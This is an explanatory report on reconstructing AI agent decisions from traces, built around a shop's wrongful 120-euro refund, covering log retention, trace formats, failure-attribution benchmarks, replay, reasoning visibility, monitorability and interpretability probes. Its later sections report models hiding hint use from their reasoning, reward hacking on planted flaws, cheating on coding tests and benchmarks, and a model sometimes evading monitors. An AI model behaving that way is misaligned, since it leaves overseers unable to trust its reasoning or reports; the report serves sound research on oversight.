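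The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, lets a company collect only the personal data it needs and keep it only as long as it needs it. People can also ask a company to erase their data, with exceptions that include data the company is legally required to keep. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't simply override these rules, because it applies unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise (*Article 19*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

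Unlike the recruitment company, the shop can't cite the AI Act as a reason to keep the customer's messages if its agent isn't high-risk. Accounting rules may require it to keep the payment record, but probably not the conversation in which she explained why she wanted a refund. It needs another justification for keeping that conversation, such as a pending dispute, and a date for deleting it.

Birkholz and colleagues suggest storing personal data separately from the audit record, deleting it automatically when the minimum retention period ends, and keeping only a cryptographic value that can verify any surviving copy of the text. This is difficult in their own format because one signature covers the whole conversation, so removing a single message invalidates it. Slides from an IETF meeting propose placing the conversation in another format, vCon, which would let an operator remove one entry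 containing personal data and keep the rest.

Sharif proposes replacing each deleted record with a tombstone. This is a record that keeps the original's ID, time and place in the chain, gives the reason for the deletion, and includes the original's digest so that the next record still has a digest to match. If the original contained a digest of its full content, Sharif recommends keeping that too. But he accepts that digests can be personal data, so the shop may have to delete the content digest if someone could guess the text.

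Tombstones can also be used to hide evidence. An employee could conceal the 120-euro refund by replacing its record with a tombstone that cites a deletion request the customer never made. The chain would still pass the check, which allows tombstones, and the original signature wouldn't reveal the fraud because it covers content that no longer exists. The shop can reduce this risk by having a second person approve each deletion, signing the tombstone with a separate key, and keeping a record of the customer's request for as long as the law permits.

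## Studies of how much can be reconstructed from traces

An unaltered log can still lack the fact an investigator needs, or the fact can be hard to find among hundreds of steps. Researchers have begun to measure both problems. One study grades trace formats by what they preserve about a decision, and a larger group of studies tests whether models can find where a recorded run went wrong.

### Seven properties in six trace formats

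Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, took one example trace in each of six formats and checked how much of a decision he could recover from it. He ran the examples through his own program, the Decision Trace Reconstructor, which looks for seven properties and gives each one of four grades:

- **Full:** the trace contains complete evidence.
- **Partial:** some evidence exists, but it is split or incomplete.
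- **Missing:** nothing of the required type appears.
- **Opaque:** the evidence exists in principle, but outsiders can't inspect it.

| Property | In the refund run | Bedrock | LangSmith | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenTelemetry | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Message, order, search result | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial |
| Policy basis | The returns policy applied | Full | Full | Missing | Full | Missing | Missing |
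| Operator identity | The shop | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Missing |
| Authorisation | The 150-euro limit | Full | Full | Full | Full | Missing | Full |
| Reasoning | Why the model chose to pay | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque |
| Output action | The 120-euro refund | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| State afterwards | The payment in the ledger | Full | Missing | Full | Full | Missing | Partial |
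| Completeness | | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

Bedrock is Amazon's service for running agents, LangSmith is LangChain's tracing product, and the OpenTelemetry column also covers Google's Vertex Agent Engine, which exports traces in that format. The completeness score is the sum of the grades divided by seven, with a full grade worth one and a partial grade worth a half.

The action was fully recoverable in all six examples, but the reasoning was not fully recoverable in any of them. The second result is partly due to Solozobov's definition of reasoning, which covers only the model's own deliberation. He excludes the "step-by-step reasoning" events that some vendors record because, in Bedrock for instance, they contain routing and tool choices.

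The OpenTelemetry example lacked the policy basis, the authorisation and the resulting state. A similar trace of the refund run would show that the shop's agent paid 120 euros and what information it had received. It would not show which returns policy the agent applied, what limit allowed the payment, or what the ledger contained afterwards. Solozobov attributes these gaps to the conventions, which define attribute names but don't require such evidence. Custom attributes could raise the grades without changing the format.

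The MCP example has the same score with different gaps. It records single messages, and shows the authorisation but not the operator's identity. It would be more useful than the OpenTelemetry example in a dispute about who permitted the refund, so the percentages alone are a poor guide to choosing a format. A full grade can also mean less than it seems to. Bedrock's example earned a full grade for policy basis because a step names "refund-policy-v3", but that name only helps an investigator who can still find the policy's text.

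The pilot is very small, with one hand-made example per format. The examples have invented contents and come with Solozobov's program. He also designed the list of properties and was the only annotator. Production traces could get higher grades if they had extra instrumentation, or lower ones if sensitive text had been removed. A "missing" grade may only mean that whoever wrote the example left the item out. Solozobov says the results don't rank vendors, and he plans a larger study with two annotators and 20 to 50 production traces per format.

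He also graded his own reference design, which scored 85.7%, no better than Bedrock or OpenAI, and his reconstruction of a 2025 incident at the software company Replit from public reports, which scored 42.9%. Until the larger study appears, the list of properties is probably more useful than the scores. A team can check whether it could fill in all seven properties from one of its own traces.

### TRAIL and Who&When

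Finding the step that caused a failure is a separate task, even when the trace is complete. Benchmarks test this task on recorded runs in which researchers have already located the errors.

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 OpenTelemetry traces of agents that searched for information or fixed software bugs. Four annotators marked 841 errors, nearly six per trace, and recorded the category of each error and the span where it occurred. The categories range from service failures, such as exceeding a rate limit, to mistakes in reasoning and planning. In one trace, the agent wrote that it would call the search agent, but its code only printed the task.

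A model has to name both the category and the span. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Some traces were too long for the models to read in full. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), which tries a newer method on the same traces, notes that the bug-fixing runs are much longer than the search runs. The original test dates from 2025 and also included o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so 11% is a poor guide to what current models would score.

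Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the one agent and one step responsible for the decisive error in a failed run, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Three experts labeled the runs by reading the logs, which took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

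The best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. The agent is easier to identify because it may act many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a prediction can name the wrong step and still get the agent right. The shop has a single support agent, so its agent score would always be 100% and would be useless.

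Who&When also attributes each failure to an agent, so it has no label for a cause such as the old document in the shop's index.

### Newer benchmarks

Several larger test sets appeared in 2026:

- TraceElephant, from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, records what each agent received as well as what it produced.
- CodeTraceBench, from *CodeTracer* (2026), covers coding agents in four frameworks.
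- LongRCA Bench, from Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, concentrates on long runs. In half of them, the agent took at least 48 more steps after the decisive error.
- Who&When Pro contains runs in which researchers planted the error. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, report the newest scores on it.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also retested methods on 126 of the original Who&When runs, leaving out the 58 produced by a hand-built team of agents.

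| Test set | Runs | Labels | Correct if | Best result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | 148 | Four annotators | Category and span match | 11% | Deshpande and colleagues |
| Who&When, all runs | 184 | Three experts | Exact step | 14.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Who&When, part | 126 | Three experts | Exact step | 45.2% | Zhao and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Experts, several rounds | Exact step | 33.3% | Chen and colleagues |
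| CodeTraceBench | Thousands | Step by step | Scored by macro F1 | 48% | *CodeTracer* |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | Human annotators | Exact step | 24.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 | Planted errors | Exact step | 90.9% | Duan and colleagues |

F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are faulty with the share of faulty steps that the method flags, so the 48% is not comparable with the other scores.

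The 14.2% from 2025 is out of date. The newer 45.2% covers only 126 runs and leaves out the hand-built team's 58, on which the best 2025 method found only 8.77% of the decisive steps. But 45.2% of 126 is 57 runs, so the newer method would still have 31% across all 184 runs even if it failed on all 58 of the hand-built team's.

### Why 91% on one test and 27% on another

RecordRoute, a program by Duan and colleagues, looks for the faulty step in a failed run without using a language model to read the run. It learns from labelled failures which words and character sequences distinguish the faulty step from the other steps in the same run. It found the exact step in 90.9% of the Who&When Pro runs, but in only 27.1% of the TraceElephant runs and 37.5% of the 126 Who&When runs, where the failures occurred naturally.

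Planted errors may be easier to find because planting them leaves marks in the text. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words, the program still found 86.8% of the planted errors, so it can't have depended much on what the agents were discussing. On agent frameworks it had not seen in training, it did much worse, finding 49.0% of the steps, compared with 49.4% for a rule that always picks the last step. A company with a home-built agent and no labelled failures would probably get results closer to 49% than to 91%.

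The last-step rule does even better on a set of retail runs, where *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that it is right 96% of the time. Many failures in that benchmark are omissions, such as stopping before doing everything required, and omissions are often labeled at the end of the run. The paper therefore compares methods with the best of three rules that ignore the content and always name the first, middle or last step. The same comparison would help buyers evaluate a diagnosis tool.

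Zhao and colleagues found a similar shortcut in their own data. One of their tests is to identify which of an agent's declared permissions it doesn't need. In one of the six data sources, the needed permission always came first in the list, so a rule that used only the order found all 510 unnecessary permissions with no false alarms.

Some wrong answers come from disagreement about which step to blame. Suppose a second agent checks the shop's refunds and approved this one. Under the rule in Who&When, the decisive step is the request to pay, since it came first and correcting it would have prevented the refund. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, it is the check, because the mistake was recoverable until the agent responsible for catching it approved the refund. Both choices are reasonable, but a method that learned one rule would be marked wrong under the other.

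Experts disagree too. Before discussing their answers, Chen and colleagues' annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level. Because the annotators initially disagreed this much, no method can be expected to match their labels perfectly.

A predicted step that is wrong but close to the error can still save an investigator time. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) measures how far predictions made with a small model lie from the labelled step in Who&When. On the automatically assembled teams, most predictions fell within five steps. On the hand-built team, many were more than 30 steps away, and someone who started reading there might never reach the error. Short lists of likely steps work better than single answers, and on the 126 Who&When runs, RecordRoute's first three choices included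 the right step 77.8% of the time.

### What missing inputs cost

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of missing part of the record. They applied the same method to the same failed runs with and without the text each agent had received, and with and without the descriptions of the agents and the system.

| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
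| Without descriptions of the agents and system | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The inputs matter most for finding the exact step. Chen and colleagues also reviewed the 184 Who&When failures, whose logs contain only the agents' outputs, and judged that a developer could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of them. Some of the low scores from 2025 are therefore due to incomplete logs as well as weak methods.

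This is the best argument from measured results for turning on content capture. If the log of the refund run recorded only outputs, it would contain the agent's request for 120 euros but not the 60-day policy it had just read, and a reviewer might conclude that the model had ignored the rules.

Complete records are not enough. Even with them and the correct answer to each task, the method missed the right step in 70% of the runs. Without the correct answer, its step score fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. The shop has the easier task once it knows that the refund was wrong, but an error may go unnoticed if no customer complains.

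### Violations that no single trace reveals

Suppose a customer returns an order worth 390 euros and asks for her money in three conversations, 130 euros each time. Each refund is under the 150-euro limit, and each trace looks normal. Only someone who reads the three traces together can see that the agent refunded 390 euros without approval.

Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, built Meerkat, a system for finding violations spread across several traces. The auditor describes in ordinary language what must not happen. Meerkat groups similar traces into clusters, and clusters into larger clusters. An agent then searches these clusters, compares suspicious traces and proposes sets that together break the rule. It also scores each trace by how likely it is to belong to such a set.

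In one test, a user had split a harmful project into six requests that looked harmless individually, and the researchers hid these among about 600 traces. They measured average precision, which is high when the six traces rank near the top. Random ranking would score about 0.01. On the biological misuse cases, a monitor that read one trace at a time scored near zero, and Meerkat scored 0.142 with the model Qwen3.5. That is much better than chance, but an investigator would still have to read many innocent traces.

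Results also varied between searches. On a hard case, Meerkat succeeded in one of ten attempts at the lowest reasoning effort and in five of ten at the highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. An empty result from a single search is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

Stein and colleagues then searched real benchmark runs and checked the findings by hand. The leading entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test for agents that work in a command line, had a pass rate of 81.8% at the end of March 2026. Using Meerkat to search the entry's 364 traces, they found that the developers' program gave the agent files with hints, which for two tasks clearly contained the exact answers. When they replaced the affected runs' results with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the pass rate fell to 71.7% and the entry dropped to 14th place.

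On CyBench, a set of security exercises, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, about four times as much as earlier audits had estimated. A careful reader could have spotted some of these cases in a single trace, so part of Meerkat's advantage comes from finding the right trace to read. Nobody has labelled all the runs, so the number of cases it missed is unknown.

A database query that adds up refunds by order would find the shop's split refunds more cheaply and reliably than an agent searching its traces. Meerkat is more useful for violations that nobody has thought to write a query for.

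An ordinary fault can also repeat across runs. OpenAI recommends looking for recurring behaviour across all of a system's traces, such as a specialist agent that keeps missing the same signal. In the refund case, the shop should search its other traces for the old policy, because any customer who asked about returns since the change may have received the wrong answer. Such searches need their own access rules because, as Stein and colleagues warn, someone who combines many traces may be able to work out which requests came from the same person.

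### Why the order of spans doesn't prove cause

In the refund run, the policy search came before the payment, but that order doesn't show that the policy caused the payment. The agent's instructions may tell it to search the policies before every refund, in which case the search would come first even if the model ignored the result. A language model that reads the trace and names the policy as the cause is inferring this from the same evidence.

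Replay can test the inference. The shop starts each replay just before the third model call, which is when the model requested the refund. In half of the replays the prompt contains the old policy text, and in the other half it doesn't. Suppose these are the results:

| Prompt | Replays | Refund requested |
|---|---|---|
| With the old policy text | 20 | 18 |
| Without it | 20 | 3 |

The refund rate falls from 90% to 15%, a difference of 75 percentage points. With so few replays, the 95% interval for that difference is wide, from about 46 to 87 points. If the policy text had no effect, chance would produce a split at least this lopsided towards refunds in fewer than two in a million experiments, so the old text clearly makes a refund more likely in this situation.

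The shop can also estimate how likely it is that the actual refund depended on the old policy text. Suppose 90 of 100 runs end in a refund with the old text, and 15 of 100 would without it. Then at most 15 of the 90 refunds would have happened anyway, so at least 75 of them, or 83%, depended on the old text. That is strong evidence about this customer's refund, but not proof, and it relies on 40 replays having measured the rates correctly.

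The model also paid three refunds without the policy, so something else in the prompt sometimes leads it to pay. Deleting the old document would therefore not prevent every wrong refund. A fixed check in the refund tool would be safer.

If the shop only removes the text, the model may refuse because it has no policy to apply. To find out what would have happened with an up-to-date index, the shop has to replace the text with the 30-day policy. It should do this before relying on deleting the old document as the fix.

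Researchers have measured only modest gains from replay so far. Chen and colleagues let a method pick candidate steps from the trace, rerun the system from those points and test alternatives. The share of runs in which it identified the right step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, about six more runs out of 220, and the agent score barely changed. *CodeTracer* reports that failed coding runs often succeed when the agent tries again with a diagnosis of its earlier mistake. This shows that the diagnosis is useful, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the failure, because good advice can help even if it names the wrong step.

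### What limits a replay

Because a model's output is partly random, the number of replays matters. With the rates above, one replay with the policy and one without would show the expected pattern, a refund in the first and none in the second, only about 77% of the time (0.9 × 0.85), so nearly one pair in four would mislead the shop. Detecting smaller effects takes many more replays. A result of 12 refunds against 9 would not settle whether the policy made a difference.

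The provider may also have updated or retired the model between the refund and the complaint, or altered hidden instructions that the operator never sees. The shop should alternate the two versions of the prompt on the same day, so that any change affects both equally. The comparison is then fair for today's model, but it may not hold for the one that issued the refund.

The replays with the original prompt are only a partial check. If only 2 of 20 produce a refund, either the model has changed or the original refund was an unlikely choice, and the replays alone cannot distinguish between the two.

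Tools that use live data cause a different problem because their results can change before a replay. An order lookup repeated three weeks later would return 66 days since delivery instead of 45, which is outside even the old 60-day window. The shop therefore has to feed the recorded tool results back to the model, along with the original date if the prompt contained one. It must also keep replays from reaching the real payment system.

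Replaying the refund decision is fairly easy because the shop needs only the model's next choice and can stop each replay once the model requests or declines the refund. Longer replays are harder because the model may take a step that the original run never took. For example, it might look up the customer's earlier returns, for which the trace has no recorded result. The shop would then need a test copy of its order system with data from the day of the original run. Chen and colleagues supply a runnable environment with every trace in their benchmark, but a company that saved only its traces would have to build one.

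Late in a long run, the old policy may also appear outside the search result. If the agent has already told the customer that she has 60 days to return the headphones, that number stays in the conversation after the shop deletes the search result. The model may still issue the refund, and the shop could wrongly conclude that the old policy had made no difference.

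## Experiments on stated reasoning and model internals

A replay can show that the old policy made a refund more likely, but not how the policy led the model to issue the payment. Investigators will look for this in the model's reasoning text, which helps only if the provider returns it and it reflects what determined the choice.

### What providers return of a model's reasoning

Anthropic returned the full reasoning text of Claude Sonnet 3.7 but switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models, according to its *Extended thinking*. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting now returns the full text. On recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, the operator gets a summary only by asking for one. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and returns a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* and SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, the documentation for the Grok models, describe similar arrangements.

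The Chinese company DeepSeek is an exception. According to its *Thinking Mode*, the API returns the reasoning text in a separate field from the answer. Operators who run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, also get the full text because their own server produces it.

| Where the model runs | What the operator can read | What the operator can store but not read |
|---|---|---|
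| OpenAI's API | Summary, on request | Encrypted reasoning, by default if OpenAI doesn't store the response |
| Anthropic's API | Summary, on request for recent models | Encrypted reasoning |
| Google's Gemini API | Summary, on request | Encrypted reasoning |
| SpaceXSI's API, Grok 4.7 | Summary | Encrypted reasoning, but not through the Chat Completions interface |
| DeepSeek's API | Full text | Nothing |
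| The operator's own servers | Full text | Nothing |

OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI also report how many reasoning tokens the model produced, and sometimes the operator gets only that count. For example, Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models* describes an interface to an older Grok model that returns the number of reasoning tokens but no reasoning field. With that interface, a trace of the refund run would show that the model wrote, say, 400 reasoning tokens before it requested the payment, but not what they contained.

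### What can enter a trace

Content capture can store only what the response contains. If the shop used Claude Opus 5.5 with its default settings, the third model call would return an empty thinking block, an encrypted copy of the reasoning and the request to pay 120 euros. With summaries turned on, the thinking block might read, "Delivered 45 days ago, policy allows 60, so the refund is fine."

A different model writes that summary. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas, but it might leave out a passing remark that the policy document looked old. The shop pays for every reasoning token, so if the response used 900 output tokens and the visible text has only 60, the investigator at least knows that most of the reasoning is missing.

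Some recent Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. When summaries are on, these updates arrive in the same kind of block as reasoning, and the operator can't tell them apart. An investigator could easily quote an update as the model's reason for acting.

A reasoning field may be empty because the operator didn't ask for a summary, the model skipped reasoning on an easy request, or Anthropic redacted the text for safety reasons. Requested summaries can also fail to appear. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a participant who seems to have inside knowledge calls this expected behaviour for the older o3 model, particularly when a request includes tools, as agents' requests nearly always do.

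Operators can't reliably get around this by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic may refuse such a request on several of its models, and a model that complied would produce a second account of the decision rather than the original text.

The encrypted blocks let the model continue its reasoning in later calls, but they complicate replays. On its newest models, Anthropic checks whether anything before a thinking block has changed and may reject the request if it has. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI instead drops the affected reasoning and states why in the response.

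The shop can swap the policy text in the refund run without trouble, because the search result is the last item before the third model call. To test the agent's instructions, however, it has to edit text that comes before the reasoning from the first two calls. It then has to either replay the decision without that reasoning, which changes both the instructions and the reasoning, or rerun the whole conversation from the start.

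A smaller problem with self-hosting is that the model produces its reasoning and answer as one stream of text, which the server has to separate. LightLLM is a program that serves open-weight models. Its *Reasoning Parser* documentation lists different parsers for different models and says that some variants of DeepSeek-R1 leave out the marker that opens the reasoning. With the wrong parser, reasoning could end up in the answer field, and a search of the reasoning field would miss it.

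### Hint experiments

Researchers can test whether reasoning text is faithful by adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether the text mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. The models followed these cues even to wrong answers, and wrote plausible arguments for them. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. The researchers read 426 of the explanations supporting wrong answers and found one that mentioned the cue.

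Those models were not trained to reason at length before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that were, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Their method has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a user's opinion or an answer key hidden in the file's metadata.
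3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning text acknowledges that the hint played a part.

Claude acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%, after a correction for answers that would have changed by chance. For hints that a model arguably shouldn't use, such as an answer obtained without authorisation, the figures were 20% and 29%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint (2,064 tokens) than when it included it (1,439 tokens), so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

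In a second experiment, Chen, Benton and colleagues trained a model on tasks with a planted flaw that let it earn full reward for a wrong answer. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six tasks, its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

These results come from 2025 models and mostly from multiple-choice questions, where a model can use a hint without writing anything down. If the customer in the refund case had written, "Your website promised me 60 days," that claim could have swayed the model in the same way as a user's opinion about the right answer, and the reasoning might still have cited only the policy document. An investigator who finds no mention of the claim in the reasoning can't conclude that it had no effect.

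### From faithfulness to monitorability

A model's stated reasoning can leave out part of what determined a decision and still show that something is wrong. Researchers therefore also measure monitorability, which *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines as how reliably a monitor can infer a given property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The monitor is usually another language model, and its errors can lower the score.

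OpenAI researchers Guan and colleagues introduced the main framework for this in 2025. OpenAI describes it as 13 evaluations in 24 environments and reports that monitoring a model's reasoning is far more effective than monitoring only its outputs. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of the evaluations and explains the types:

| Type | What the monitor has to work out | In the refund run |
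|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether something added to the input influenced the response | Did the old policy lead to the refund? |
| Process | Which steps the model took to solve the task | Did the model compare 45 days with 60? |
| Outcome property | Some property of the final response | Is the model about to break a company rule? |

In that study, the monitor reads the reasoning and some context but not the final answer, so it can't simply work backwards. For outcome properties, the score is

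g = √(sensitivity × specificity)

where sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags and specificity is the share of innocent ones that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80% of wrongful refunds and leaves 90% of proper ones alone scores about 0.85. One that flags every refund has a specificity of zero and scores zero.

Intervention tests are harder to score because, as *Learning to Be Monitored* points out, the model might have produced the same outcome without the intervention. In the invented replays of the refund decision, the model paid the refund in 90% of runs with the old policy text and 15% without it. Some of the refunds paid with the text might have been paid anyway, so a monitor that doesn't attribute all of them to the policy may be right.

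*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that allows for this. Let p₁ be the success rate with the intervention and p₀ the rate without it. At least a share R of the successes must be due to the intervention, where

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

and the monitorability score is the share of successes that the monitor attributes to the intervention, divided by R, with a maximum of 1. Counting a refund as a success, the replays give R = 0.83. A monitor that blames the policy for 10 of the 18 refunds scores 0.56/0.83, or 0.67. At 15 of 18 it reaches the maximum.

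But a monitor that attributes all 18 refunds to the policy also scores 1, even if it found nothing useful in the reasoning. The score depends on how many refunds the monitor attributes to the policy, not on whether it picked the right ones, which nobody can know for a single run. A buyer who sees a high monitorability figure also needs to know how often the same monitor raises false alarms when there was no intervention.

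### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's monitorability had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The Stack reported in *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* that the system card, the longer safety report on the model, calls the decrease "substantial".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline in monitorability to shorter and less informative reasoning. Astra seems to need to write less down before it acts. When it writes at length, its monitorability mostly recovers, though in a few tests the reasoning remained less faithful or harder to read. Shorter reasoning makes the refund harder to investigate, because a strong model can compare 45 days with 60 without writing the comparison out.

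The results were mixed. A monitor that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, and in a few tests Astra's reasoning had become more faithful. Some apparent differences between the models were monitor errors. In a test of whether the model asks for consent before acting, part of the gap came from two runs in which long reasoning text caused such errors, for instance about whether approval came before the code ran.

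OpenAI also measured how well Astra controls the form of its reasoning when a user asks, for example, for only lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI treats this as an early warning, since a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it. However, *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship between them depends on the kind of control and the kind of test, so neither measure can replace the other.

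In tests designed to provoke it, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, although OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text.

Although Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, OpenAI reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but it had little to gain from publishing the decline in monitorability. The lower number of flags is also somewhat weaker evidence of better behaviour if the monitors relied on Astra's reasoning, which has become less informative.

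Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each token. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until a model's reasoning steps became completely opaque.

### What incomplete reasoning text can still reveal

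Reasoning text is still one of the better ways to catch misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote down what it was about to do, and a monitor that read this reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions.

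Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest a reason in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish reasoning that merely justifies an answer from reasoning the model needs to reach it. In the hint experiments, the model could take the hinted answer and justify it afterwards. A model that has to work through 30 steps, each depending on the last, generally has to write some of them down, so the text is part of how it reaches the answer. The research organisation METR found support for this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When the hint was difficult to use, the models' reasoning nearly always showed them using it.

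The shop would therefore probably learn more from the reasoning text of an agent that spent an hour reconciling accounts than from that of an agent that approved a single refund.

Searching the reasoning from many runs also helps. Suppose the agent has a habit of paying refunds whenever a customer sounds angry, but its reasoning mentions the anger in only 25% of cases. One refund would probably not reveal the habit. Across 20 such refunds, the chance that at least one text mentions the anger is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%, if the omissions are independent. They may not be, since a model could leave out the same motive every time. Still, a shop that searches many runs has a much better chance of finding the habit than one that reads only the text of the disputed refund.

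A damaging admission in a model's stated reasoning therefore justifies an investigation, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model behaved well. The advantage of reading a model's reasoning could also shrink as models change. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-authored a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo noted in its report on Astra's results. OpenAI now says the Astra results show that auditing models requires more than reading their reasoning.

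### Probes

One such way is to use probes on the activations that the model computes for each token. To build a probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the property, runs them through the model and saves the activations from a chosen layer. The simplest probe then learns a weight for each number and computes

score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations for one token, w the learned weights and b a constant. A high score means that the activations resemble those from the texts with the property.

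In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. They trained on simple pairs of honest and dishonest statements and tested on more realistic situations, such as a model concealing insider trading. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still concluded that this was not good enough for a robust defence.

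Even a good probe is hard to use when deceptive answers are rare. If 10 of the shop's 10,000 monthly conversations contain one, a probe with those error rates would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alert in eleven would be real. This assumes that the error rates carry over to the shop's customers, which they may not.

A probe could in principle give the shop information that no trace contains. Suppose someone trains one to detect out-of-date documents, and its score is high just before the model requests the refund. The model may then have represented the policy as out of date and requested the refund anyway, which would be a different fault from failing to detect that the policy was old.

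But the probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not have used it. The probe may also have learned something that tends to accompany outdated documents, such as an early year in the text. To test whether the information affected the decision, a researcher has to change the activations along the direction the probe reads, let the model continue, and see whether it still pays. This resembles a replay, except that the change happens inside the model. A change in behaviour is good evidence of an effect, though the intervention may also disturb other things the model represents in the same activations.

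### Circuit tracing and the global workspace

Probes test for a property chosen in advance, whereas researchers use circuit tracing to try to map the steps that led from one prompt to the output. They first train a substitute for parts of the model, built from "features" that usually correspond to recognisable concepts. They then calculate how strongly each feature influenced the others and the output on that prompt, which gives them a graph. Finally, they suppress or replace features in the original model to check whether the graph was right.

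Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that features for Texas, a step the model didn't state, were active between the features for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

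In another example, the model added 36 and 59 using one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. This explanation was plausible but did not match the model's own computation.

The method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tried. The substitute doesn't match the original model perfectly, so part of each computation remains unexplained. The method also doesn't explain why the model's attention moved information from one part of the text to another, which matters a great deal when someone asks why a model relied on one paragraph of a policy. The prompt for the refund decision has 2,910 tokens, and according to Anthropic, understanding a graph could take a few hours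 even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a paper on a "global workspace". The term comes from a theory in cognitive science that information becomes available to many mental processes at once by entering a shared space. If a language model has a comparable set of shared representations, an investigator would want to know whether the 60-day rule was among them when the model requested the refund. Finding it there would make it more plausible that the rule influenced the request, but the shop would still need to remove the rule and see whether the model still paid the refund.

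### Who can log internal readings

Ordinary APIs don't return activations, so only the provider of a closed model can record them. The provider can also read the model's full reasoning, while the operator gets a summary. OpenAI, for example, runs misalignment monitoring on all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, so its records of a disputed run could be considerably better than the customer's.

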